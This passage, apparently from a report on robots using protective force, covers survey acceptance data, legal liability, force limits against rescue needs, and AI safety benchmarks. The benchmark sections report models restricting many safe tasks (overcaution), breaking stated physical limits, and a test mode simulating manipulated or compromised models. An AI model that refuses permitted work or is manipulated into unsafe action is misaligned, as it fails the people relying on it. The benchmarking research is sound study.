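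Each participant watched eight animations in random order, all eight seconds long. In each one, an attacker targets a victim and a defender steps in. Participants rated their agreement that the defender's actions were acceptable, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five of the videos varied the bodies of the defender and attacker, and the other three varied the force a humanoid robot used against an attacker using lethal force.

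| Video | Defender | Attacker | Defender's force | Country with higher acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human | Human, non-lethal | Push | United States |
| 2 | Humanoid robot | Human, non-lethal | Push | United States |
| 3 | Self-driving car | Human, non-lethal | Push | United States |
| 4 | Human | Humanoid robot, non-lethal | Push | No significant difference |
| 5 | Humanoid robot | Humanoid robot, non-lethal | Push | No significant difference |
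| 6 | Humanoid robot | Human, lethal | Lethal | United States |
| 7 | Humanoid robot | Human, lethal | Push | Japan |
| 8 | Humanoid robot | Human, lethal | Disarming | Japan |

Average acceptance fell below neutral only for the self-driving car in Japan. Differences between videos were significant (p < 0.001) and accounted for about 17 per cent of the variance in ratings, after excluding variance due to other effects. The overall difference between the two countries accounted for less than 1 per cent and just missed significance (p = 0.056). Differences in how the two countries ranked the videos accounted for about 7 per cent.

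Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot, and the humanoid to the car (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Americans also rated the car below the other two, but showed no significant preference for a human over a humanoid.

Participants in both countries preferred a robot that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker to one that used lethal force. Americans were more willing than Japanese participants to accept lethal force, as Cooney and colleagues had predicted. Japanese participants rated the disarming video highest of the eight and the video of the robot pushing the lethal attacker second. They also accepted the humanoid's push more readily against a lethal attacker than against a non-lethal one, which fits the legal idea of proportionality. Americans' ratings of those two pushes did not differ significantly.

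The comparison between countries is less reliable than it looks from the p-values. Men made up 69 per cent of the American recruits but only 48 per cent of the Japanese, and Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to favour firearms and force more than women do. The filter removed 58 Americans but only five Japanese participants, so some careless answers may remain in the American data and hide its smaller differences. Cooney and colleagues also don't know which states the Americans came from, and some participants may have given the answers they thought acceptable.

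The choice of videos also limits the findings. No human defender used lethal force, so the survey can't separate dislike of a robot with a gun from dislike of anyone with a gun. More importantly, the viewer always knew who was attacking whom, and the defender stopped the attack. Cooney and colleagues left it to later work to study how people react when a robot tries and fails, and whether they mind if it acts autonomously or under remote control. The survey is therefore decent evidence that people in both countries accept a robot that successfully defends the right person, but hardly any evidence that they would let the robot decide when to do so.

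### Whose right is the robot using?

Even if most people approved, the robot would need a legal basis for using force. American law lets a person defend someone else. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson explain in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) that the tests of imminence and proportionality apply as they do in self-defence, and that a reasonable belief in the danger is enough even if it proves mistaken. A woman who mistakes a play fight for an assault and pulls one man off the other may still have a defence if her mistake was reasonable.

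A robot can't claim this defence for itself. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot is property, with "no intrinsic right" to preserve itself as a human may. They are discussing people who defend themselves against robots, but if a robot has no right to protect itself, it is hard to see how it could have a right to protect others. Permission to use force therefore has to come from a person, such as the robot's owner, maker or operator.

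When a robot has an operator, it is fairly simple to say who holds the belief, because she forms it and uses the robot as her tool. Without an operator, there may be nobody who holds a belief about the particular attack. The owner may be asleep, and the programmer decided years ago how to classify attacks in general. Fights also change quickly. Zhu and colleagues cite *Rowe v. United States*, in which a man who had kicked another regained his right to self-defence by stepping back, and an owner can't have formed a belief about such a change in advance.

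Some legal scholars have looked for ways round the limits on robots using force, according to Cooney and colleagues' review. Terzian argues that robotic weapons can count as "arms" under the Second Amendment, which would give Americans a right to be defended by robots. Joh rejects the comparison between future security robots and spring guns, which fire at anyone who trips a wire, because robots will have some ability to tell a deadly threat from an innocent mistake. Simmons would let police robots briefly detain suspects and perhaps use non-deadly force under strict management, but not deadly force. Joh's distinction is the most useful for a home robot, but it holds only to the extent that the robot can tell a threat from a mistake.

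Now suppose that the care home robot mistakes a hug for an assault and breaks a resident's wrist. There are several people he might hold responsible:

- **The maker or programmer.** Welsh told Bartneck that he would be responsible for his own code, or the company that hired him would, and that this includes the choice of training data. He expects insurance to cover the cost, as car companies are arranging for self-driving cars.
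- **Whoever switched the function on.** Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) argues that, under the law of war, responsibility can fall on the person who signs off an autonomous weapon's configuration, or on the commander. The nearest equivalent here is the manager who enabled the robot to restrain people, but the law of war doesn't settle civil claims.
- **The owner.** Calo asks whether the law might treat robots like animals, so that an owner could be held responsible if a robot hurts people more than once. That would do little for the first person it hurts.

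The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that future military robots could be blameworthy. Welsh disagrees and compares a robot to a puppet on a string. In either case, a robot has no money to compensate someone whose wrist it breaks.

The resident might also fight back. Zhu and colleagues argue that a person who reasonably fears a robot may damage or destroy it, even if the threat is minor, because the robot is only property. They want manufacturers to say so publicly. A resident whom the robot seized by mistake should be free to break its arm. It is less clear whether the man with the stick may do the same, because that could depend on whether the robot was holding him lawfully.

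Proponents reply that the law can assign responsibility in advance. The maker and insurer would pay for mistakes, and the robot's settings and recordings would show who authorised what. Cooney and colleagues suggest that robots might one day have protections like those "good Samaritan" laws give human rescuers. Assigning responsibility in advance deals well with compensation, but it doesn't by itself make the force lawful, because an insurer can pay for a broken wrist that nobody had the right to break. A legislature would have to grant that right and say when it applies, perhaps using conditions like those in Cooney and colleagues' definition. Rescue needs less new law, since the pedestrian's presumed consent justifies most of what the robot does to her.

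A duty to intervene would also create liability for failing to act. Cooney and colleagues ask whether a victim could sue the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner that kept cleaning during an attack and drowned out the calls for help. Such a claim looks weak, because people don't expect a vacuum cleaner to defend them. It would be much stronger against a company that had sold its robot as a protector, but that company would also have to pay damages if the robot seized the wrong person.

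## Whether saving a life needs more force than the limits allow

An exception for protective force matters only if the contact limits would prevent robots from saving people. A uniform limit does a pedestrian no harm if a robot can pull her out of the way of a bus with 160 newtons on her forearm, but if the rescue takes more force, anyone who defends the limit has to accept that some people will die because of it.

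The table compares four actions with the limits that DGUV prints. *Injuries associated with mechanical chest compressions and active decompressions* (Petrovich, Berve and colleagues, 2023) reports the compression force, which machines recorded while treating patients. The other three figures are illustrative calculations for a 70-kilogram person and would change under other assumptions.

| Action | Force (N) | Body region | Quasi-static limit (N) | Transient limit (N) |
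|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest compression by machine | 460 | Chest | 140 | 280 |
| Push to 2 m/s in half a second | 280 | Back and shoulders | 210 | 420 |
| Catching a fall after a 0.3 m drop | About 1,700 | Pelvis | 180 | 360 |
| Stopping a lunging man by the forearm | 350 | Lower arm | 160 | 320 |

All four figures exceed the quasi-static limit, and only the push stays below the transient one.

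### Chest compressions

When someone's heart stops, a rescuer presses on the breastbone about 100 times a minute to keep blood moving. The LUCAS 2, a battery-powered piston, does the same job, pressing about five centimetres deep. Petrovich and colleagues studied 114 people who died after treatment with it or a modified version in Oslo between 2015 and 2017. The median force was 460 newtons, more than three times the quasi-static chest limit, and the middle half of cases fell between 400 and 530 newtons.

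Human rescuers press about as hard. *A randomized cross-over study of the quality of cardiopulmonary resuscitation among females* cites measurements on adult patients in which pressing the chest down 38 millimetres took between 98 and 530 newtons, depending on its stiffness. A robot could therefore press a few soft chests to that depth without exceeding the limit. But the American Heart Association recommends about 50 millimetres, which took roughly 500 newtons in the computer model described in *Finite Element Analysis of a Rib Cage Model*. The case report *Association of arterial blood pressure and CPR quality in a child* gives an average force of about 265 newtons even for a two-year-old weighing 13 kilograms.

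A compression force of 460 newtons exceeds both the quasi-static and the transient force limits. The quasi-static limit applies, even though each compression is brief, because the patient is lying down and his chest can't recoil. A larger pad wouldn't help, because the pressure is already within the limit for the breastbone when the force is spread evenly over four square centimetres. A machine kept within the force limit would not press deep enough to work.

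Autopsies of the 114 people found broken ribs in 69 per cent, a broken breastbone in 46 per cent and damage to internal organs in 9 per cent. The machine may not have caused all of these injuries, because patients first received a median of ten minutes of compressions by hand. Petrovich and colleagues found no significant link between higher force and broken ribs, but their sample was too small to rule one out. A broken rib is clearly a proportionate injury for someone who will otherwise die, but it is far worse than the bruises that the force limits exist to prevent.

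### Pushing or pulling someone clear

Accelerating a 70-kilogram person from rest to two metres per second in half a second takes an average force of 70 × 2 / 0.5, or 280 newtons. ISO/TS 15066 allows that force on the back in a transient contact but not in a quasi-static one, and it sets the boundary between the two at half a second.

The pedestrian doesn't need to reach any particular speed, though. She needs to be out of the way in time. Under a constant force *F*, a person of mass *m* who starts from rest moves a distance *d* in a time

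*t = √(2md / F)*

Moving her one metre takes 0.71 seconds at 280 newtons, 0.82 at the quasi-static limit for the back and 0.94 at the limit for the forearm. The time varies with the inverse square root of the force, so a large cut in force adds relatively little time. The extra 0.23 seconds at the forearm limit could still be decisive, since a bus at 50 kilometres per hour covers about three metres in that time. A robot that took hold of both arms could use 160 newtons on each and make up the difference.

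The robot needs more force if she is already walking into the road. Changing her velocity from 1.4 metres per second forwards to two metres per second backwards within half a second takes 476 newtons, which exceeds the limit even for transient contact with the back. The calculation leaves out the push of her feet against the ground, which reduces the force the robot needs if she steps back and increases it if she braces.

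Reaching her may take longer than moving her. If the back has the same effective mass as the chest, its transient limit and stiffness allow the 12-kilogram robot in the earlier speed calculation to make contact at about 0.74 metres per second. At that speed, the hand takes 0.68 seconds to cover half a metre, compared with 0.25 seconds at two metres per second. The robot could move fast and slow down just before contact, but its braking would then have to be reliable enough to count as a safety function.

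DGUV's rule that a robot must not knock anyone over is also harder to meet than the force limit. If the pedestrian's centre of mass is ten centimetres behind her toes and she doesn't step forward, a steady push of about 50 newtons at shoulder height will topple her. Almost any push strong enough to move her out of danger would knock her over unless the robot also held on to her, and an old woman saved from a bus this way could break her hip in the fall.

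### Catching a fall

Catching someone takes much more force, because the robot has to absorb the energy of the fall while gravity keeps pulling. If a person drops freely through a height *h* and the robot stops her over a distance *s*, the average force is

*F = mg(1 + h/s)*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With a drop of 0.3 metres and a stopping distance of 0.2, a 70-kilogram person needs about 1,700 newtons. Stretching the stop to 0.6 metres reduces this to about 1,000. No stopping distance can bring it below her weight of 687 newtons, and the highest force limit anywhere on the body is 440, for a transient contact with the thigh.

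Padding can bring the pressure within the limits, but not the force. An airbag touching the person over 400 square centimetres would spread 1,700 newtons to just over four newtons per square centimetre, a small fraction of any pressure limit. To meet the force limits as well, the robot would have to share the load among several parts of the body or leave some of it on the person's legs.

The robot can do the second by acting early, while most of the person's weight is still on her feet. Holding her still at the pelvis, at about the height of her centre of mass, takes a horizontal force of *mg* tan *θ*, where *θ* is the angle of lean. This force is 121 newtons at 10 degrees and reaches the pelvis limit of 180 newtons at about 15 degrees. The calculation ignores the speed she has gained, so in practice the robot would have to catch her sooner.

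Most fall-prevention robots stay close to the user for this reason. *Mobile Robotic Balance Assistant (MRBA)* (Li, Foo and colleagues, 2023) describes a powered wheelchair base that follows a walking person, with two arms attached to a belt and thigh harness. When the robot senses a loss of balance, brakes stiffen the arms within 0.28 seconds. In tests, it detected more than 93 per cent of self-induced falls and raised no false alarms. It can support people weighing up to 80 kilograms.

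Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DRBA*, tested a related robot on nine people aged 69 to 88, most of whom had had a stroke. Eight could walk with it without a therapist's help, and on average they walked 36 per cent faster than with that help. The robot detects a fall from a sudden rise in the weight on its arm, then locks the arm until the user presses a button. Wang and colleagues measured walking but not the force of a catch, which would be hard to cap in the usual way because it comes from the falling body and not from a motor.

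MIT's E-BAR, a remote-controlled robot with handlebars on either side of the user, has no harness. *Elderly Bodily Assistance Robot (E-BAR)* (Bolli and Asada, 2025) reports that the robot's four airbags can catch and steady a falling person within 250 milliseconds. In free fall, a body drops about 0.3 metres in that time, the same distance as in the calculation above. MIT News' *Eldercare robot helps people sit and stand* reports that the airbags don't cause bruising, but doesn't say how much force they apply. One older volunteer tried the robot in household tasks such as getting out of a bath, which is too little evidence to show that it can safely catch a frail person.

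FallGown, an inflatable skirt with a climbing harness, spreads the load further still. In the tests reported in *FallGown* (Coram, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a member of the research team leaned slowly until they tipped over. The widest version, on a wheeled frame, prevented 14 of 15 falls, failing once, when a wheel came off. The air inside is only 0.14 newtons per square centimetre above the surrounding pressure, about a thousandth of the chest's pressure limit, although the harness also carries some of the load. However, the skirt is 1.4 metres wide and difficult to get through doorways.

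In some designs, the person grips the robot. *Handle Anywhere* (2022) describes a mobile handlebar that supported a significant part of a healthy young adult's weight. Hanging from a bar by both hands puts about 340 newtons on each hand, well over twice the quasi-static limit for hands, usually without injury. Exceeding a contact limit is a weaker sign of danger when people control the contact and can let go.

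### Lifting and dragging

An unconscious person can't grip anything or take weight on her legs. If the friction force is half her weight, dragging her across a floor takes about 340 newtons. A robot could do this with two hands under her shoulders, each applying about 170 newtons, which is within the limit of 210. Lifting her takes at least 687 newtons, so the robot would need to support her at several points to stay within the limit.

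The contact limits may not cover the worst injury, because a robot can damage a neck by letting the head drop while every grip stays within its limit. *ResQbot* (2018) raises this problem with the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, which lifts casualties in its two arms and may leave the spine or neck unsupported. Some rescue robots instead draw the casualty onto a platform with a conveyor belt. *Finding Biomechanically Safe Trajectories for Robot Manipulation of the Human Body* (2023) describes how to plan a robot's movements so that it straightens a crumpled casualty while keeping the strain on muscles and joints within limits. Dragging can also injure the skin. A draft ISO document on contact with moving machine parts, *Safety of machinery*, treats sliding contact as a separate class, in which the surface pulls sideways on the skin as well as pressing on it.

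### Restraint

Studies of restraint tend to record positions, equipment and deaths rather than the force used. Holding a patient usually takes four to six people, according to *Physical restraint within the prehospital Emergency Medical Care Environment*, a review of emergency care. Four people holding one limb each could apply a total of 760 newtons without exceeding the quasi-static limits, with 160 on each forearm and 220 on each thigh. A two-armed robot holding a man by his forearms could apply only 320 newtons.

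Suppose the man with the walking stick weighs 70 kilograms and lunges at two metres per second while the care home robot holds one forearm. Stopping him within 0.4 metres takes an average force of 350 newtons. To stay within the 160-newton limit that protects his arm, the robot has to let him travel nearly 0.9 metres, which may be far enough for the stick to hit the victim.

Long restraint has the opposite problem, because a robot could kill someone without exceeding any limit. *Incidents of sudden death during restraint of agitated individuals in Sweden* reviews 52 deaths between 1992 and 2024. In 47 of them, the person was mainly face down, and according to the records, some had pressure on their backs. The study includes only people who died, so it can't show how dangerous the position is. But a robot could press on someone's back with 200 newtons, about the weight of 20 kilograms, for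 ten minutes and still comply with the limit, which is based on pain and bruising rather than on whether the person can breathe. Any rule for robotic restraint would need to limit position and duration as well as force.

### What medical devices are allowed to do

Ambulance crews can use a machine that presses at three times the chest limit because the robot standards exclude medical devices, which have their own rules. The manufacturer has to state the device's intended use, including which patients it suits, and show with clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. For a compression machine, that means weighing broken ribs against the death it may prevent. The risk assessment in the service-robot draft has no step for counting a death the robot may prevent.

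There is substantial evidence for compression machines, but not all of it is reassuring. *Mechanical CPR* describes three clinical trials that found no difference in injuries between manual and mechanical compressions, and a fourth that randomly assigned 374 patients specifically to compare serious organ damage. *Abdominal organ injury in cardiac arrest*, a 2025 review, found liver injuries in 1.1 to 29 per cent of patients after mechanical compressions, compared with 0 to 3.1 per cent after manual ones. The highest figure came from a small study in which resuscitation lasted nearly twice as long in the machine group. The LUCAS records the force and depth of every compression, so investigators can check afterwards what it did to a patient.

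Guidelines can further limit when chest-compression machines are used. In 2015, the European Resuscitation Council recommended them where good manual compressions were impractical or would endanger the rescuer, according to *Corpuls CPR Generates Higher Mean Arterial Pressure Than LUCAS II*.

A robot could get permission for a single task in the same way. Catching falls is a good candidate, because the user puts on the harness beforehand, knows what the robot will do and can take part in a trial. The manufacturer could test one kind of catch on one group of patients, and the robot would stay within the ordinary limits for everything else.

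Chest compressions by a humanoid would be harder to certify, because its safety functions would have to allow a force of about 500 newtons for that task and no other. The robot could more simply fetch a dedicated compression machine for a person to fit to the patient. The machine would supply the necessary force, so the robot's arm would not need a higher limit.

The medical route works less well for the pedestrian, because she isn't a patient and hasn't consented. No ethics board would approve a trial in which robots pushed people out of the path of real buses. But a manufacturer could test the push on dummies and padded volunteers, and the extra force needed is modest. A safety standard with a separate, fixed limit for pushing people out of danger might be enough.

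Defensive force fits worst, because clinical evidence normally weighs benefits and harms to the same patient. Here the man with the stick would suffer a sprained wrist so that someone else avoided a fractured skull. Users may also not keep to a narrow intended use. *Physical Harm and Death in the Context of Coercive Measures*, a review of restraint in psychiatry, mentions vests whose manufacturer gave clear safety instructions that some users disregarded.

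For compressions and catching falls, where the force needed is furthest above the limits, certifying robots for named tasks could therefore replace a general exception. But certification can't cover an emergency that nobody listed. If shelving collapses on a warehouse worker, a robot certified only to catch falls may not exceed the ordinary force limits to drag him out. A general exception would allow this, but nobody would have tested how hard the robot could pull before it injured him more than the shelves had.

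## Whether a robot can tell when force is justified

Certifying a robot for one named task settles in advance when it may use extra force, but a robot that protects people on its own judgement has to recognise those moments itself. In 2016, Asaro doubted that a machine could do this. Researchers have since tested parts of the problem, first with small wheeled robots and more recently with the language and vision models that now direct many robots.

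The robot has to establish that the threat is real, identify who poses it, conclude that no milder step will work in time, and notice when the danger is over. In the care home, the man may be raising his stick to reach something on a shelf, or the other resident may have hit him first.

A rescue is usually easier to judge than a defence against an attacker, because the robot doesn't have to interpret an attacker's intentions. A robot could therefore be good at rescuing people but unfit to defend them. Even in a rescue, such as pulling a pedestrian back from the path of a bus, the robot has to predict that she won't stop by herself and that a shout would come too late.

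### A robot that heads someone off from a hole

Winfield's example of a person about to walk into a hole comes from an experiment on predicting harm. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres. One robot, called A after Asimov, had to drive to a goal past a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Software gave A the hole's location, and a motion-tracking system supplied the robots' positions. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. It could steer round obstacles, but it had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

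Twice a second, a program that Winfield and colleagues call a "consequence engine" simulated about 30 possible moves for A. It ran each simulation ten seconds ahead to predict what would happen to both robots. Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four moves, where 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
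|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the move least dangerous for the human. Here it moves ahead and to the right and risks a collision, because every other move ends with the human in the hole.

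With one stand-in, A kept H out of the hole in every run. It left its route and cut in front of H, and H's own obstacle avoidance turned it away. A then carried on to its goal.

Winfield and colleagues next added a second stand-in, H2, so that both were heading for the hole from the same distance. In 33 runs, robot A saved one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times, according to a blog post by Winfield (2014). It therefore saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs.

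In the 14 failures, A had time to save one of the robots. It set off towards one, detected that the other was in danger too, and changed course, which Winfield calls dithering. The program chose again every half-second, and nothing committed it to its previous choice. Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two robots, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. When A did save a robot, it had usually detected one danger first because of small differences in starting position and timing.

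An engineer could stop the dithering by making the robot stick to its first choice. That would work in the case of the hole, but it could be dangerous in a fight. The robot may keep holding the man with the stick after he has dropped it, or after the other resident has picked it up. It needs to persist long enough to finish a rescue but still be able to abandon a mistake, and the right balance probably differs between the two kinds of force.

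The perfect score with one stand-in also depended on information that a robot in the street wouldn't have. A knew exactly where the hole was, and H was certain to fall in unless something stopped it. A real pedestrian walking towards the kerb usually stops there. H never stopped by itself, so the experiment didn't test whether A would intervene when no rescue was needed.

### Proving that the rule works

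Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a program on a five-by-five grid, small enough for software to check every possible run. At every step, two simulated humans each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole in the middle.

They proved that the robot always reached its goal. They also proved that if it believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to that person, it never later came to believe the person had fallen into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because in some runs the hole lay between the robot and the person.

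The second proof shows that the program acts correctly on the robot's beliefs, but it can't show that those beliefs are true. A robot that mistook a hug for an assault could pass the same kind of check.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later version that ran on Nao robots, which are small humanoids. It evaluated a sample of the available moves instead of covering the area with a grid, as the e-puck version had. It scored each move by how close it would bring people and the robot to danger, and how close it would bring the robot to its goal.

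None of these versions included an attacker. The 2015 program ranks humans above robots but adds up the harm to all humans, so it would protect the man with the stick as fully as his victim, as Asimov's law would.

### Rules in plain English

Winfield's rule works only if a programmer has given each danger a number. A robot that runs on a language and vision model can instead take its rules as ordinary sentences. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues call a list of such rules a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The software puts the constitution in front of each request to the model, then asks the model whether a proposed action would violate it.

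Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had AI models write most of the rules. They began with pictures of homes and offices, taken from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A model suggested a way to make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One of these rules is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

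Thousands of rules written like this overlap and conflict, so a merging program adds them one at a time and leaves out any that repeat an existing rule or raise an ethical problem. Another program has a language model invent a case in which following a rule would turn out badly, then rewrite the rule to deal with it. The program repeats this until the model finds no more such cases. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review the result, and say the constitutions in their paper are for research, not for use where safety has to be guaranteed.

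Their example amends Asimov's First Law, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating if read strictly. The amended law requires the robot to "minimize harm", which permits the operation and would also permit protective force, such as a rescue that leaves bruises.

Other generated rules would hinder a robot trying to protect someone. One requires the robot to "obtain consent before performing any actions", and another forbids assumptions about the "consent or intentions of others". A robot that obeyed them literally would have to ask the pedestrian's permission while the bus approached, and could never infer a person's intentions from a raised stick. A third rule, "I should avoid swinging my arm at high speed near any person", would slow the robot's reach. All three are sensible for a robot that clears tables, and they come from scenes in which the robot's own action was the danger.

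Written rules can also cause false alarms. In a live demonstration, a model with a generated constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also objected to cutting a banana, because it classed the banana as fragile.

### How well the rules match human judgement

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test constitutions. Some of its questions pair a picture with an instruction, some come from American hospital reports of injuries, and the rest are moral dilemmas. A model scores a point when it agrees with human raters on whether an action is undesirable.

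The same group made a second benchmark, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), from fiction. They had a language model recall moments from 824 works, mostly science fiction, in which a robot or AI made an important decision. The model turned these into 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. Three people labelled a test set of 51 questions from six works, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

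The fictional machines' decisions matched the raters' views only 21.2 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, matched them 79.4 per cent of the time without a constitution and 95.8 per cent with the best constitution. People can manipulate such models into directing a robot to do something unsafe, so both benchmarks also have a mode that simulates a compromised model.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, compromised | SciFi, normal | SciFi, compromised |
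|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

A different set of 128 rules, generated from pictures, got the highest overall ASIMOV score, 84.3 per cent. This is the average of its scores in normal mode (87.7 per cent) and compromised mode (80.9 per cent). In normal mode, the best generated rules scored only about four percentage points higher than having no constitution. Even this difference overstates the benefit of the rules, because a model without a constitution has to answer a vaguer question, whether the action is desirable.

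The 95.8 per cent also needs care because it covers only the 189 answers on which all three raters agreed, many of them to easy questions, such as whether a defence computer should launch a nuclear strike on the world's cities. It also comes from Asimov's laws after one amendment, which raised that score but lowered the other three in the table. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that short, general rules leave more to the model's own sense of right and wrong. If so, an exception that tells a robot to weigh one harm against another is only as trustworthy as the model's judgement, whereas a specific rule such as "Do not exit the fenced area" depends much less on that judgement.

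### What became of a self-defence rule

SciFi-Benchmark includes a rule on force that comes from *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a robot uprising: "I shall not initiate violent actions against humans unless in immediate self-defense." Sermanet and colleagues saw that a robot could use this exception to justify hurting people. They had a language model repeatedly list the rule's ethical problems and rewrite it. After five amendments, the rule forbade a robot to defend itself "if it poses any risk of harm to a human".

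That rule is better for a machine that its owner can repair or replace. It also shows that amending a robot's laws can restrict its use of force as well as permit more, since the same general approach had relaxed the First Law for the surgeon.

Neither version of the rule covers whether a robot may defend someone else. A robot in the care home would have to rely on its general rules, which conflict here. It should leave the man alone under a rule against actions that could cause harm or distress, but grab his wrist under a rule to minimise harm. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that rules in a constitution can conflict, and say that people must review ethical questions as complex as self-defence before anyone deploys such a robot. If the constitution's writers don't settle the question, the model will determine the answer during the attack.

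### From written scenarios to video

In the first ASIMOV benchmark, the model judges an action that somebody has proposed. But when a robot might need to use force to protect someone, usually nobody has asked it to do anything. ASIMOV-2.0 comes closer to this situation. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether models can recognise a danger, predict how an action would affect it and identify when it is too late to act.

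In written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse at judging whether a proposed action would reduce the danger, where the best models scored about 74 per cent. In one example, a three-year-old has one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and the proposed action is to tell her. A robot would have to make a similar judgement to decide whether a milder step than force would be enough.

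Recognising risks was harder still from video, which is all a robot at the kerb would have. Jindal and colleagues made short, realistic clips based on hospital injury reports. Accuracy was 27 per cent lower than with written scenarios for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent lower for GPT-5, with a smaller drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower than large ones.

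The models also had to give the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, and it came within half a second of the human answer in 56 per cent of clips. Moving the pedestrian one metre takes between 0.7 and 0.9 seconds at the forces calculated earlier, so a 0.75-second error could use up all the time the robot has. A robot could allow for the error by acting sooner, but it would then grab more people who were about to stop on their own.

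Models also struggled to apply a robot's physical limits. Jindal and colleagues told models what a robot's gripper or arms could not do, then asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. After training on 200 more examples, a robotics model broke the limit less often than any major model tested. A force limit written into a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for one built into the control system.

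*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an AI model for robots, describes several layers of protection. Separate lower-level systems for tasks such as collision avoidance supplement the model's high-level reasoning about safety. This is a good design for ordinary work, but collision avoidance could block a rescue, just as a protective stop could.

According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying autonomous robots, Google's Gemini Robotics 2 release of July 2026 added another test, ASIMOV-Agentic. *ARC* argues that such a test checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

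### Results for 2026 models

Newer models still make many mistakes. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks in homes, workplaces and public places, using pictures from generated videos. For each task, the model had to choose whether to proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a mistake or call for human help. A decision counted as fully correct only if the model also identified the risk and proposed a workable next action.

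The table shows results for four of the sixteen models that Cui and colleagues compared. The first results column is for single images, and the other three are for image sequences.

| Model | Fully correct, single images | Fully correct, sequences | Went ahead when it should not have | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
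| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.5% | 52.8% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 88.3% | 1.8% |

The leading models rarely miss a danger, but they often treat safe tasks as dangerous. RoboBrain, a smaller open model built for robots, goes ahead with nearly everything, including dangerous tasks, so it almost never restricts a safe one. After Cui and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 safety examples, the models no longer went ahead in any of the sequences when they should not have, but they restricted 71.9 per cent of the safe tasks.

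Some of the models' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Three other experts relabelled 320 of the tasks, and their majority vote matched the official answer for 94.0 per cent of the single images and 91.7 per cent of the sequences. Both figures are still far above the models' scores.

Excessive caution does little harm when it only makes a robot slow down or ask a needless question, but it would do much more if the robot responded to danger by taking hold of people. *EmbodiSafety* doesn't test that response, because none of its six options is to use force on a person. When the robot can't handle a danger safely, the correct answer in the test is to call for human help.

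### Answering correctly and acting correctly

A model may choose the right response and still handle it badly. In some *EmbodiSafety* sequences, the right choice was to proceed with precautions. When GPT-6 Astra chose that option and correctly identified the risk, its plan for doing so still failed in 27.1 per cent of cases. The model only had to write the plan, not carry it out.

Other tests measure movement. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) presents scenes in which a robot should stay still to avoid injuring someone, and checks whether models that control robots directly would move. Eight widely used models moved in 95.67 to 100 per cent of the scenes. This shows that they had not learned to stay still, but not that the robots would have hurt someone nearly every time, because even a very small movement counts as unsafe. Safety training reduced another model's rate from 98.92 to 9.67 per cent.

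That training could hinder a rescue, though. The trained model did worst in scenes with a risk of falling, where it still moved 18 per cent of the time. Each of those movements counted as an error in the test, but a robot meant to catch people has to move when somebody starts to fall. A developer would have to teach it to tell a fall it might cause from one it could prevent.

*LEASH* (2026) tests a way to make robots safer when a general-purpose model directs them. In simulation, the method reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm from 11.23 per cent to zero. On a physical robot, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models caused no observed harm in 13 runs each. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because a robot that does harm in one run in five would still complete 13 runs without harm about 5 per cent of the time. Grok 4.7 had a harm rate of 38.46 per cent on the physical robot even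 with the method in place. Some of the harm came from unstable motion rather than unsafe decisions, so better moral judgement wouldn't have prevented it.

### One attack in a million encounters

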